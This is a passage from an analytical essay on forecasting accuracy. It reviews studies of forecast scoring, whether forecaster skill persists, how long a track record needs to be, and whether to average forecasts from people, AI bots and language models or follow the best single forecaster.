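*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) addressed some of these problems with stricter rules. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the study, chose 17 documents for their rigour and relevance, including United Nations projections and Kahn and Wiener's book. One contained no forecasts of its own. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from the rest, nearly all of them clear enough to check, and used a standard dictionary to interpret vague words. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997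 and 2003.

Every forecasting method did better than uninformed guessing, and forecasts based on trends did better than those based on expert opinion. Forecasts of the economy were the least accurate. Mullins found no difference in accuracy between forecasts for ten years ahead and those for more than twenty, and events were as likely to come early as late. These results are more encouraging than Luu's and come from far more forecasts than Albright's.

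However, the team verified only 57% of the forecasts it could in principle have assessed, because time was short and information was often missing. The unverified forecasts may have been less accurate than the rest, since it's usually easier to find out when a technology arrived than to confirm that nobody ever built it. Most of the documents were official reports and institutional studies, so the findings may not apply to a single author with a big idea.

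### Predictions that never reach the list

Even a complete collection of published predictions leaves out everyone who didn't publish. People who expect the next decade to resemble the last one have little reason to write an article saying so, and editors have little reason to print it. So people who publish predictions probably expect more change than most informed people do. Scoring their predictions shows how far to trust published forecasts, which isn't quite the same as how well people in general can predict the future.

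Jessica Taylor collects AI predictions every year and scores those that have come due. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she evaluates twelve predictions about 2025. She marks one as correct, one as partly correct, and ten as false or probably false, though one of those ten was close. Most overestimated AI progress. Taylor calls her collection a convenience sample and warns of a selection effect, because people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to think AI will soon be impressive. By contrast, in surveys that put the same questions about 2025 and 2026 to whole groups of forecasters, most people underestimated AI progress.

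Taylor's scores also required judgment. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marked this false "in the relevant sense", because she doesn't think the number of lines is the right measure. Someone who counted lines might have scored it differently.

A long list of authors can contain fewer separate opinions than names. Muehlhauser examined a collection of individual AI forecasts and found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, one close-knit group of futurists, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Members of one circle are likely to share errors, so it is better to choose authors from different circles or to give each circle one vote.

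### Automatic scoring

The main obstacle to a larger baseline is labour. Arb's study took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the texts. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer describes how the organisation Sage tested whether language models could do the rest. Spicer gave OpenAI's o1 model a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. The model found 10 of the 14 and gave 7 of those the same score as Arb, on Arb's scale of 2 for right, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss and 0 for wrong. Spicer suspects that it skipped two predictions about fertility because they didn't seem to concern technology, and merged two about space with similar ones.

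Agreement on seven out of ten is promising but weak evidence by itself, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Spicer had also adjusted the instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so this wasn't an out-of-sample test. The number of predictions o1 found in the article varied from 12 to 17 between runs. Later models would probably be more consistent, but agreeing with Arb isn't the same as being right, as the argument over Heinlein's aircraft shows. Spicer didn't try to automate the difficulty ratings and expected that to be harder.

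A commenter on Taylor's list suggested a program to collect and score the predictions of about 100 leading AI commentators, perhaps starting with predictions of benchmark results, which are easy to check. If commentators' hit rates varied as much as those of the three novelists, and their errors were unrelated, the standard error of the average would fall from 4.6 percentage points to 0.8. But the most popular commentators may have gained their followers through dramatic predictions or one famous correct prediction, so a random sample of everyone who writes about AI would be a fairer baseline.

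## How well past accuracy predicts later accuracy

To find out whether a forecaster will do as well as before, researchers need to test the same person on new questions. Psychologists did this with volunteers forecasting world events and found that good forecasters mostly stay good. But economists who tested professional forecasters of growth and inflation found that hardly anyone stays more accurate than the rest.

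### The top 2% a year later

The best-known evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which began its first year, 2011–12, by randomly assigning 2,246 people to twelve groups that differed in training and in how members worked together. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) explains that the project then put the five most accurate people from each group, 60 superforecasters in all, into five elite teams of twelve. The paper calls them the top 2%, though 60 out of 2,246 is nearer 3%.

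Mellers and colleagues found no sign that the 60 superforecasters fell back towards the average on the second year's 114 questions, as they should have if they had mainly been lucky on the first year's 85. They beat every other group by a wide margin. The table gives average Brier scores in the second year, halved to match the modern scale.

| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
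|---|---|---|---|
| Trained individuals | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Trained ordinary teams | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

The superforecasters had better records than everyone else, but they also had better teammates. A member of the project told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, that people in the elite teams interacted more and looked for more information. The project didn't leave half of the 60 in ordinary teams, which would have cleanly separated the effect of their teammates from that of their own ability.

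The authors conclude that political forecasting is at least partly a skill, and that top performers acquired it faster by working together. The first-week scores support the claim that skill matters. Being in a team improved trained forecasters' scores by only 0.01 that week, while the superforecasters were 0.075 ahead of the ordinary teams. Teamwork could explain that lead only if it helped the superforecasters far more than it helped anyone else. It could explain more of the lead in later weeks, when ordinary teams were 0.04 ahead of individuals and only 0.045 behind the superforecasters.

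AI Impacts, a research group, reviewed the project's papers and Philip Tetlock's book about it. It reports that, across all forecasters, accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next, and that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Over all four years, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days before an outcome than regular forecasters were 100 days before it.

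The 0.65 is good evidence of lasting skill, since most of the forecasters it was calculated from never joined an elite team. The shrinkage formula implies that a forecaster should expect to keep about two-thirds of a lead. But the figure may partly reflect help from teammates. The project left many returning forecasters in the same kind of group, so those who had useful teammates one year probably had them the next.

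The 70% is harder to explain by individual skill alone. If scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.65 from year to year, about 27% of the top 2% should be in the top 2% again, which is well above the 2% expected from pure luck but far below 70%. Working in elite teams probably made up for much of the good luck that the forecasters lost. So the 70% is a fair guide to what happens when an organisation picks its best forecasters and lets them work together, but it's too high for a forecaster who is picked and then works alone.

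### How quickly a record becomes useful

In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) studied a later tournament in which the organisers assigned people to research groups at random. The first season, in 2018, had 188 questions. The main analysis covers 326 volunteers, who answered an average of 14 questions each. The second season, in 2019, had 398 questions and 547 paid online workers, who answered an average of 55 each.

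The researchers ordered the questions by when they resolved. They scored everyone on the first 10 questions, the first 20 and so on, and each time checked how well these scores and other facts about the forecasters explained accuracy on later questions. They compared three ways of scoring past accuracy. The simplest compared each person with others on the same question. The second also adjusted for when people made their forecasts, because forecasting gets easier as the outcome approaches, which makes people who answer late look better than they are. The most complex used a statistical method from exam marking and also gave more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from bad ones.

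| | Volunteers, after 80 questions | Paid workers, after 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple score | 34% | 41% |
| Adjusted for timing | 41% | 48% |
| Exam-style score | 57% | 53% |

Each percentage is the share of the variation in forecasters' later accuracy that a model explained. Every model also included test results, personal details and how active people had been, so the percentages don't measure the predictive power of past accuracy alone. The question counts are for questions that had resolved in the tournament, and most people had answered only some of them.

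Past performance, which includes both accuracy and activity, became more informative than the tests and personal details once 20 questions had resolved. Among the volunteers, though, the number of forecasts a person had made was at first the most useful measure of past performance. Past accuracy became the most useful after about 40 questions, and adding past performance didn't clearly improve the model until 60. Among the paid workers, who all had to make at least five forecasts a session, past accuracy was the best predictor from the start.

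Himmelstein and colleagues also fitted their models on earlier questions and tested them on later ones. Depending on the scoring method, the correlation between predictions based on past performance and later accuracy was 0.28 to 0.41 for the volunteers and 0.48 to 0.55 for the paid workers. Adjusting for timing helped in both seasons, but the exam-style score was not significantly better than the simpler timing adjustment.

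### Signs of skill before there is a record

Someone hiring a new forecaster has no past scores to use. In the same out-of-sample tests, predictions based only on psychological tests and personal details had a correlation of about 0.2 with later accuracy in both seasons. Numerical reasoning tests were the most dependable of these measures. Education was the best single predictor among the volunteers but useless among the paid workers, only 11% of whom had a degree. Once past scores were available, adding the tests hardly changed the predictions.

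*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found a similar profile in the Good Judgment Project. The best forecasters reasoned better, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. They also spent longer on their forecasts and updated them more often, which can be observed from the start of a tournament, before any question resolves.

Employers and clients often judge forecasters by their explanations. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* compared the quality of these explanations with other signs of skill. A language model rated each written explanation on sixty features, such as whether the reasons matched the stated probability and whether the writer oversimplified. The researchers used the previous season's results to combine the ratings into one score. The comparison covers 990 forecasters over three pairs of seasons in the Good Judgment Project.

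| Sign of skill | Average correlation with a forecaster's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.70 |
| Making smaller updates | 0.57 |
| Quality of written reasons | 0.55 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.52 |
| Length of written reasons | 0.30 |

Past accuracy predicted later accuracy better than the written reasons did, even though the reasons had a slight advantage because they came from the season being predicted. Part of the 0.70 reflects steady effort, since the accuracy measure also gave higher scores to people who answered more questions. The quality of the reasons predicted the accuracy of a single forecast slightly better than the forecaster's past accuracy did, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.13, both low because a single outcome is mostly luck.

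Forecasters' written explanations were more useful for identifying weak forecasters than for identifying the best ones. Among the third of forecasters with the worst explanations, accuracy rose steeply as the explanations improved. The rise was only a third as large among those with the best explanations. Someone who relies on gut feeling, oversimplifies or is extremely confident is probably a poor forecaster.

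People who rated the explanations did worse than the language model. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 with a measure of length, although length was almost unrelated to forecast accuracy. Readers who are impressed by a long memo should probably discount that impression.

### Professional economists

Studies of economists are much less encouraging. The Cleveland Fed's *Mirror, Mirror, Who's the Best Forecaster of Them All?* (2007) examined economists' forecasts of growth and inflation since 1983. Those who did better than average one year were no more likely to do so again than they would be by chance.

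D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, tested 309 forecasters from the Philadelphia survey between 1968 and 2009. They divided each person's squared error by the average for that quarter, so that nobody was penalised for forecasting in a turbulent year. They then randomly reassigned each quarter's forecasts among the participants, so that only luck separated the participants' scores. They did this 1,000 times and compared the results with the real rankings. The table shows their results for output in the current quarter, where 1 is an average score and lower is better.

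| Forecaster | Real score | Range in 90% of shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Better than 95% of all 309 | 0.25 | 0.16–0.33 |
| Better than 95% of those with ten or more forecasts | 0.50 | 0.53–0.63 |
| Worst of those with ten or more forecasts | 6.74 | 1.96–3.36 |
| Better than 95% after removing the worst fifth | 0.59 | 0.59–0.69 |

Among all 309 forecasters, the best did no better than luck would produce. Among those with at least ten forecasts, the better half seemed slightly too accurate for luck to explain, and the worst were far too inaccurate. A few terrible forecasters can make everyone else look skilled in this test, because the shuffle spreads their forecasts across the whole group. D'Agostino and colleagues therefore removed the worst fifth and ran the test again. This time the best did no better than luck would produce, and the researchers concluded that most participants had about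 equal ability.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Removing people for bad scores also removes some who were only unlucky, and it narrows the real gaps in skill, making them harder to detect. Even so, the forecaster a quarter of the way down the ranking did better than expected from the shuffles for both output and inflation, in the current quarter and a year ahead. For current output, this forecaster scored 0.73, compared with 0.81 to 0.86 in the shuffles. The remaining economists probably did differ in skill, though not by much.

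Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2020), in *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?*, set a harder test by asking whether anyone could beat the average of the other forecasters. Bloomberg's surveys of 14 American economic indicators gave them 1,001 comparisons between a firm's forecasts and a baseline, and they corrected for the number of tests.

After the correction, only two firms beat the average, each on a single indicator. No firm beat it across all the indicators together, and 36 did significantly worse. The firms' forecasts still had some use, since 49 firms beat a simple statistical model that predicted each indicator from its own previous value. But a client who already had the average had almost no reason to look for a firm that could beat it. The test can't rule out that such a firm exists, because the correction is so strict that a firm with a small but real lead would probably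 fail.

All these methods identify the worst forecasters more easily than the best. One reason is that squared error can't fall below zero, and even a perfect forecaster can't foresee everything, but there is no limit to how badly someone can do. The worst forecasters may also repeat the same fault every time, such as not trying. D'Agostino and colleagues suspect that some participants didn't take the survey very seriously.

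### Why the volunteers and the economists differ

The volunteers probably varied more in ability and effort than the economists. A tournament that recruits through blogs and alumni associations gets some people who read the news for hours and others who guess. Economists who forecast for a living have similar training, and their employers have presumably screened out some of the weakest. A forecaster's record is much more trustworthy when skill varies more within the group. If luck has a spread of 0.02, for example, raising the spread of skill from 0.01 to 0.03 raises the reliability of scores from 0.20 to 0.69.

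Volunteers also answered more varied questions than the economists did. A person who forecasts an Italian resignation, a Mexican election and the price of gold gets three fairly separate tests. The average economist in the Philadelphia survey stayed for 20 quarters and forecast the same few indicators each time. Year-ahead forecasts made each quarter overlap, so one unexpected recession can make several in a row inaccurate.

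Economists also have little room to stand out because they share the same data. D'Agostino and colleagues found that in some quarters nearly all the forecasts were too high, and in others nearly all were too low. When forecasters share most of their error, the differences that could reveal skill are small. Tournament forecasters can gain an edge by finding an obscure local report, noticing a change before others do, or updating often, whereas the economists all answer at about the same time.

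The kind of forecast matters too. Clements (2020), in *Are Some Forecasters’ Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better*, ran a similar test on economists' probabilities instead of their point forecasts and found that some individuals really were better than others. Stating probabilities for a whole range of outcomes is harder, and Clements explored whether the differences arose because newcomers are worse at it.

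The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they used different baselines. The Good Judgment Project's correlation measures whether people who beat other individuals do so again. Qu and colleagues asked whether anyone beats the pooled forecast, so both results can be true.

### How many questions to ask for

The paid workers' results can be used to estimate roughly how long a record should be. The workers answered about 27 questions in each half of the season, and their simple scores in the two halves had a correlation of 0.54. The table below shows the correlation to expect between two sets of questions of a given length, assuming luck averages out in the usual way as questions are added. The last column assumes a group whose skill varies half as much, which may be closer to a panel of professionals.

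| Questions each person answered | Mixed group | Group with similar skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

A reader choosing among ordinary forecasters should therefore ask for each one's record on at least 50 settled questions, or 100 to 200 if the candidates are all experienced professionals. The questions should be mostly unrelated and the same for every candidate. If there are fewer than about 20, it also makes sense to give some weight to the candidates' test results, how they update their forecasts, and the reasons they write down.

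A study that follows too few people can't settle whether skill lasts, however many questions they answer. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* reports on two rounds of COVID-19 forecasting by English public health staff. It found minimal correlation between people's results in the two rounds, but only nine people took part in both. In a sample that small, a correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.65, the figure from the Good Judgment Project.

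Ruling out a very bad forecaster can take far fewer questions than finding a very good one. In the Philadelphia survey, ten or more forecasts were enough to show that the worst participants weren't just unlucky. So a client with short records for a dozen forecasters may be able to drop one or two with some confidence, long before there is good reason to pick out the best one.

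## Relying on one forecaster, a chosen few or everyone

Past accuracy gives at least a rough ranking of forecasters. With it, one can follow the top forecaster, average the forecasts of the top few, or average everyone's. The choice depends on how much the forecasters differ in accuracy, how correlated their errors are, and how reliable the ranking is.

### Averaging with a worse forecaster

Suppose Ann's forecasts typically miss by 10 and Bob's by 15, neither is biased, and their errors are unrelated. Their error variances are 100 and 225. The error variance of their average is a quarter of the sum, or about 81, so the average typically misses by about 9. Ann does better by averaging her forecast with Bob's, even though his error variance is more than twice hers.

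More generally, let *a*² be the better forecaster's error variance, *b*² the worse forecaster's, and *r* the correlation between their errors. Then:

error variance of the average = (*a*² + *b*² + 2*rab*) / 4

The average beats the better forecaster if this is less than *a*². With unrelated errors, that is true as long as *b*² is less than three times *a*². The limit falls as the errors become more alike:

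| Correlation between errors | Averaging wins if the worse forecaster's error variance is less than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 times the better one's |
| 0.2 | 2.4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times |

If Ann's and Bob's errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average typically misses by 10.9, while Ann alone typically misses by 10. Giving Bob's forecast the best weight, 14%, reduces the typical miss to 9.8. If Bob typically missed by 20, the best weight would be zero.

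All this assumes that everyone knows who is better. Suppose one of two forecasters has four times the other's error variance, and their errors are unrelated. Following the better one beats averaging, but following the wrong one is much worse than averaging. Someone who has to guess should pick a single forecaster only if they are more than 92% sure of choosing the better one. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that threshold falls to 75%.

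### Why people pick an expert anyway

In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006), Richard Larrick and Jack Soll reported experiments in which many participants thought that the average of two people's estimates would be no more accurate than the typical estimate. This mistake was less common when participants saw the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth more often. Larrick and Soll call this *bracketing*, and it allows errors to cancel.

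*The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, describes a similar test with 96 adults. In the test, a committee of five people forecasts attendance at a film series, and their average misses are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. Of the 96 participants, 67 said 30 when asked how far off the average of the five forecasts would be. That is right only if the five forecasts never fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the errors are unbiased and follow a bell curve, the answer is about 15 when they are unrelated and about 24 when their correlation is 0.5.

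The participants had some reason to be wary of the whole committee, because its best member misses by only 10. Averaging can reach 10 in this example only if the errors offset one another more than unrelated errors do. But the participants had been told who was best, and outside an experiment people have to work that out. Mannes and colleagues reviewed research on how well group members do this and concluded that people can usually identify the better members of a group but not its best member. Confidence and talkativeness often mislead them.

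People who already have an opinion are even less willing to average. They typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, whereas a simple average would move them 50%. The 30% is itself an average, and people often choose one estimate outright instead of combining the two. In one study that Mannes and colleagues describe, people kept their own estimate 36% of the time, adopted the adviser's 10% of the time, and landed near the midpoint only 17.5% of the time.

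Relying on the most recent winner is risky. The economist Sung Won Sohn came first on the Wall Street Journal's panel for the second half of 2005, but ranked 34th for growth and 32nd for inflation with forecasts for the next six months.

### Averaging the best few

A *select crowd* is a compromise. Someone ranks the forecasters by past accuracy, then takes a plain average of the top few. They only have to identify some of the better forecasters, not the best one, and they leave out the worst.

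A worked example shows why about five is a good number of top-ranked forecasters to average. Suppose 50 forecasters have an average Brier score of 0.20 and a spread in skill of 0.01. On a typical question, their forecasts have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The table gives the expected Brier score on new questions from averaging the top-ranked members' forecasts. The first column of scores is for a ranking that is pure luck, and the other two are for track records with reliabilities of 0.20 and 0.80.

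| Forecasters averaged | Ranking is pure luck | Record of 100 questions | Record of 1,600 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.180 |
| Top 3 | 0.192 | 0.183 | 0.175 |
| Top 5 | 0.190 | 0.182 | 0.175 |
| Top 10 | 0.189 | 0.183 | 0.176 |
| All 50 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.188 |

With records of 100 questions, the top forecaster should beat the group's average member by 0.010 on new questions, and the top five should each beat it by about 0.008. Using five forecasters instead of one therefore lowers average skill by about 0.002, but averaging five different forecasts improves the score by 0.010. If forecasters are equally good, five of them provide four-fifths of the error reduction that an unlimited crowd would, whatever the correlation between their errors. Each forecaster after the fifth adds little and is probably less skilled than the last, so adding more soon stops helping.

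The top five do well even when the ranking is worthless, scoring only 0.002 worse than the full crowd. Choosing three, five or ten forecasters makes little difference, which helps because nobody knows the ideal number beforehand. However, the example slightly overstates how well small groups do, because it assumes that the best forecasters disagree with one another as much as everyone else does. If they agree more closely, averaging them helps less.

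Mannes and colleagues found much the same in real data. They used 40 sets of laboratory estimates, of things like temperatures, distances and prices, from nearly 1,400 people. They also used about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators from the Philadelphia survey, made six months ahead between 1969 and 2009. They ranked people only by earlier answers, so the tests were out of sample, and for the economists they gave recent accuracy more weight. Groups of the three to six highest-ranked people almost always beat the top-ranked individual, and they did at least as well as the whole panel.

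The published version of this research, *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), extended the comparison to 90 data sets and added simulations. Following the top-ranked person and averaging everyone each worked well in some settings and badly in others, while a select crowd of five was accurate across a wide range of settings. The article also reports three experiments on what people prefer. Participants disliked the average of a whole crowd but were happy to use the average of a few good forecasters, so a manager who refuses to average everyone's forecasts may well agree to average those of a select few.

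A select crowd of economists doesn't need much skill to match the panel. When forecasters share most of their error, the other 30 or 40 add very little to the first five. The economists' result is therefore compatible with other studies of the same survey, which found that hardly anyone stays more accurate than the rest.

### Giving better forecasters more weight

A select crowd weights its chosen forecasters equally and ignores the rest. Another method gives everyone a weight that depends on how useful they have been. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, measure usefulness by each forecaster's *contribution*. This is the score of the crowd's average forecast with that person included minus its score without them, averaged over the events they forecast. For a yes-or-no event, the score is 100 × (1 − Brier score), so higher is better.

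Suppose three people put the chance of an event at 90%, 80% and 40%. Their mean is 70%, and without the third person it would be 85%.

| | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd's score with the third person | 91 | 51 |
| Crowd's score without them | 97.75 | 27.75 |
| Third person's contribution | −6.75 | +23.25 |

The dissenter gains far more when the crowd is wrong than they lose when it's right. But if events to which the other two give 85% happen 85% of the time, the dissenter's contribution still averages about −2. To contribute positively on average, they need to disagree when the others are overconfident.

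This differs from rewarding people for a good Brier score. Everyone scores well on an easy question and badly on a shock, so ordinary scores are little help in identifying who contributed. Budescu and Chen drop everyone whose contribution is negative and weight the rest in proportion to their contributions. If three people have contributions of 3, 1 and −2, their weights are 75%, 25% and zero.

They tested the method on a website where 1,233 volunteers forecast current events, concentrating on the 420 who had answered at least ten questions. It beat both a plain average and an average weighted by each person's own accuracy. They got similar results with professional forecasts of two economic indicators over 53 quarters, collected by the European Central Bank. The advantage came from finding people who consistently outperformed the crowd.

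Ten events is a short record, however. When the crowd is badly wrong, a forecaster's contribution can be so large that one lucky dissent could outweigh nine ordinary forecasts. This is the same danger as trusting someone for a single bold call, so a cautious user would ask for more events or limit how much any one event can count.

Elsewhere, weighting has often worked less well. Economists have repeatedly found that a plain average beats combinations with carefully estimated weights, a result that James Stock and Mark Watson named the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004. It is a puzzle because the best weights can't do worse than equal ones. In *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2009), Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis explained that people have to estimate the weights from past errors, which are affected by luck, so the estimated weights differ from the best ones.

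With two forecasters, using the wrong weights adds error variance that grows with the square of the weights' distance from the best ones. Estimated weights are therefore worth using only if they are typically closer to the best weights than equal weights are. When the forecasters are similarly accurate, equal weights are already very close. The table gives rough figures for two unbiased forecasters with unrelated errors.

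| Worse forecaster's error variance, compared with the better one's | Past forecasts needed before estimated weights beat equal ones |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 440 |
| 1.25 times | 80 |
| 1.5 times | 26 |
| 2 times | 10 |

More forecasters make the problem worse, because each one adds a weight to estimate. With ten forecasters and 100 past questions, the noise in freely estimated weights raises the error variance about 10% above what perfect weights would give. With 35 economists and 20 years of quarterly forecasts, the increase is about 75%. Forecasters on a panel rarely differ enough in skill for even perfect weights to make up for that increase.

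Budescu and Chen's method avoids some of this noise because it scores each person separately, without estimating how people's errors relate to one another. Dropping people with negative contributions probably also helps, since bad forecasters are easier to identify than good ones. A related method, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, weights experts by how well they answer test questions whose answers the organiser already knows. Budescu and Chen cite two comparisons in which Cooke's weights generally beat both equal weights and the best expert. They also cite Soll and Larrick's warning that such weights tend to rely too heavily on a few people, which is risky when the test questions differ from the real ones.

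Someone who wants to use weights without risking much can set each forecaster's weight halfway between its estimated value and an equal weight. Averaging a select crowd is a cruder way to do something similar, since it uses the record only to decide whom to include.

### Tournaments of people and of bots

Two studies of large groups of human forecasters differ on whether selecting the best forecasters improves accuracy. In *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found that small elite crowds in the Good Judgment Project's tournament were more accurate than larger, less elite ones, both in prediction markets and when teams stated probabilities directly. In *Wisdom of the Crowd vs. "the Best of the Best of the Best"* (2023), Nikos Bosse found that the median forecast of the whole Metaculus community beat groups of the site's top forecasters on yes-or-no questions.

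The difference may come from how the elite groups worked. The superforecasters worked together and kept their forecasts up to date. A group that an analyst selects afterwards from Metaculus users never worked together, and some of its members may have forecast once and never updated, whereas the site's full crowd always includes somebody who has read today's news. A select crowd chosen from a public website therefore needs members who will answer questions and update their forecasts.

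Selecting forecasters by their record is less useful in financial markets. In the M6 competition, teams forecast which of 100 shares and funds would do best, and most failed to beat a benchmark that gave every asset the same chances. The organisers found some value in combining the teams' forecasts. When a group has so little skill, a good record is mostly luck, so a client would have had little reason to rely on the leading team.

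At the other extreme, AI forecasters vary enormously in quality. Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots (programs built around language models) forecast real events, and then compares a team of ten bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the professionals' probability. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the bots did worse. A score of −12 is like giving 71% to something that happened when the professionals gave it 80%.

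*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten-bot team scored −0.26 in summer 2026, practically level with the professionals. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

In the spring tournament, the professionals answered 99 of the 297 scored questions, and Metaculus chose the ten bots by their total score on the other 198. So the bots weren't picked for doing well on the questions that produced the −0.26, which would have made the comparison unfair. Metaculus has used this selection rule since early 2025, so the summer team presumably qualified in the same way.

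Even with the rule, the test isn't completely realistic. The qualifying questions ran over the same months as the questions in the comparison, so nobody could have picked the exact team in January. Bot makers could also change their bots during the season. The test shows that skill carries over between sets of questions asked at about the same time, but predicting who will do well next season is slightly harder.

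The spring results also show how the size of the team mattered:

| Bot team, spring 2026 | Score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Top bot alone | −4.51 |
| Top 2 to top 10 | About −2 |
| Top 30 or more | Clearly worse |

A team of four had the best score, but the results were too noisy for Metaculus to tell which size from one to ten was best. The result resembles the worked example for select crowds, except that adding everyone does far more harm. One reason is that the field contained many weak bots. Another is that Metaculus itself ran more than a third of them, using the same basic prompt with different language models, including old ones. Their errors were probably quite similar, and a large group of similar forecasts has a lot of influence on a median.

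Averaging also seems to have helped the bots more than the professionals. In spring, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, yet the professional team beat the bot team by only 1.25 points per question. The professionals could read one another's forecasts and comments, so they had probably used much of the group's information before anyone combined their answers. The bots worked separately, which leaves more errors for averaging to cancel, especially if a team includes different kinds of bot. Jan Flatley-Feldman, who made the best open-source bot that season, included the model Grok because its forecasts correlated weakly with those of the others.

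### A single model that beat nearly every average

Some evidence goes against averaging altogether. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, studied 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. During the fundraising, they had 19 language models predict which project in each pair would raise more. Each model compared every pair twice, once in each order, and its wins gave a full ranking. Three investors with business-school training also ranked the projects, and 346 managers compared a few pairs each.

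The table shows how closely each ranking matched the money raised, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what random guessing would produce.

| Ranking | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, averaged | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 0.74 |
| The three best models, averaged | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor, averaged | 0.67 |
| Single models, typical result | 0.51 |
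| Best investor alone | 0.45 |
| The managers, combined | 0.19 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro alone beat every larger group the researchers tried, including all the models together and all the models and people together. Only one pair of models did better, and its lead was too small to be statistically significant. Csaszar and colleagues conclude that, for this task, picking the best model works better than averaging. They also warn companies against an "augmentation trap", in which a manager with worse judgment than the model makes its forecasts worse by editing them.

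The warning about managers is sound, and the two-person rule explains why. When one forecaster is much better than the other, an equal average includes too much of the worse one's error. But the advice to select the best model is useful only to someone who could have identified Gemini as the best before the fundraising ended.

The obvious way to choose a model at the time was by its benchmark scores. Csaszar and colleagues list three for each model, and each would have led to a different choice. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest on a test of broad knowledge, but the Claude models ranked near the bottom of the language models at this task. DeepSeek's reasoning model led on programming. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort led on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. It would have been a good choice, since it scored about 0.7 at this task, roughly the same as the average of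 the three best models. Humanity's Last Exam was the only one of the three benchmarks that clearly tracked success, but the researchers discovered this after they had the outcomes.

It is also unclear whether Gemini was really the best. With only 30 projects, its lead over GPT-5 could easily have been luck. The researchers repeated the test on 26 new projects, where GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 0.69 and Gemini scored 0.63. GPT-5 Mini, second in the first round with 0.71, fell to 0.49. Many of the new projects raised almost nothing, which made them harder to rank, so somewhat lower scores were likely. Across all 19 models, the rankings in the two rounds had a correlation of 0.54. First-round results therefore helped identify good models but did not reliably identify the best one. The average of the top three has the same problem as Gemini, because the researchers chose its members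 after seeing the results. A fair test would compare the first-round winner with the average of the first-round top three on the second set of projects.

The managers' poor result is weaker evidence about crowds than it seems. Each manager compared only three pairs of projects, so their ranking combined about 1,000 separate judgments rather than averaging 346 full rankings. The result also depends on the measure. If each forecaster had backed their five favourite projects, the managers' picks would have included 85% of the money that the five most successful projects raised, against 50% for the best investor. But a vacuum cleaner and a ring for controlling a computer raised 78% of that money, so this measure mostly reflects whether a forecaster had both in their top five.

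Csaszar and colleagues also tried running the same model ten times on the second set of projects and combining the results. Three of the four models they tested improved slightly, one got much worse, and the average change was about zero. If the errors of different runs have a correlation of 0.9, ten runs are worth only about 1.1 independent ones. Someone with money for ten runs would do better to spend it on different models or on one stronger model.

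### How much better the chosen forecasters have to be

Whether to use one forecaster, five or a whole crowd depends on how much more accurate the chosen ones are. The table compares them with a crowd of 50 equally accurate, unbiased forecasters. It shows how far their error variance must fall below a typical crowd member's to match the accuracy of the crowd's average, if the correlation between errors is the same throughout.

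| Correlation between errors | One forecaster must be lower by | Each of five must be lower by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 78% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 4% |

One forecaster is the right choice when the gap in skill is huge and obvious beforehand. Mannes and colleagues give the example of a diner whose heart stops in a restaurant, where people should look for a doctor rather than take a vote. A single forecaster can also be enough when everyone else relies on the same information and that person has additional information. For most questions about politics or the economy, nobody has a record good enough to justify an advantage of 49%, or even 20%.

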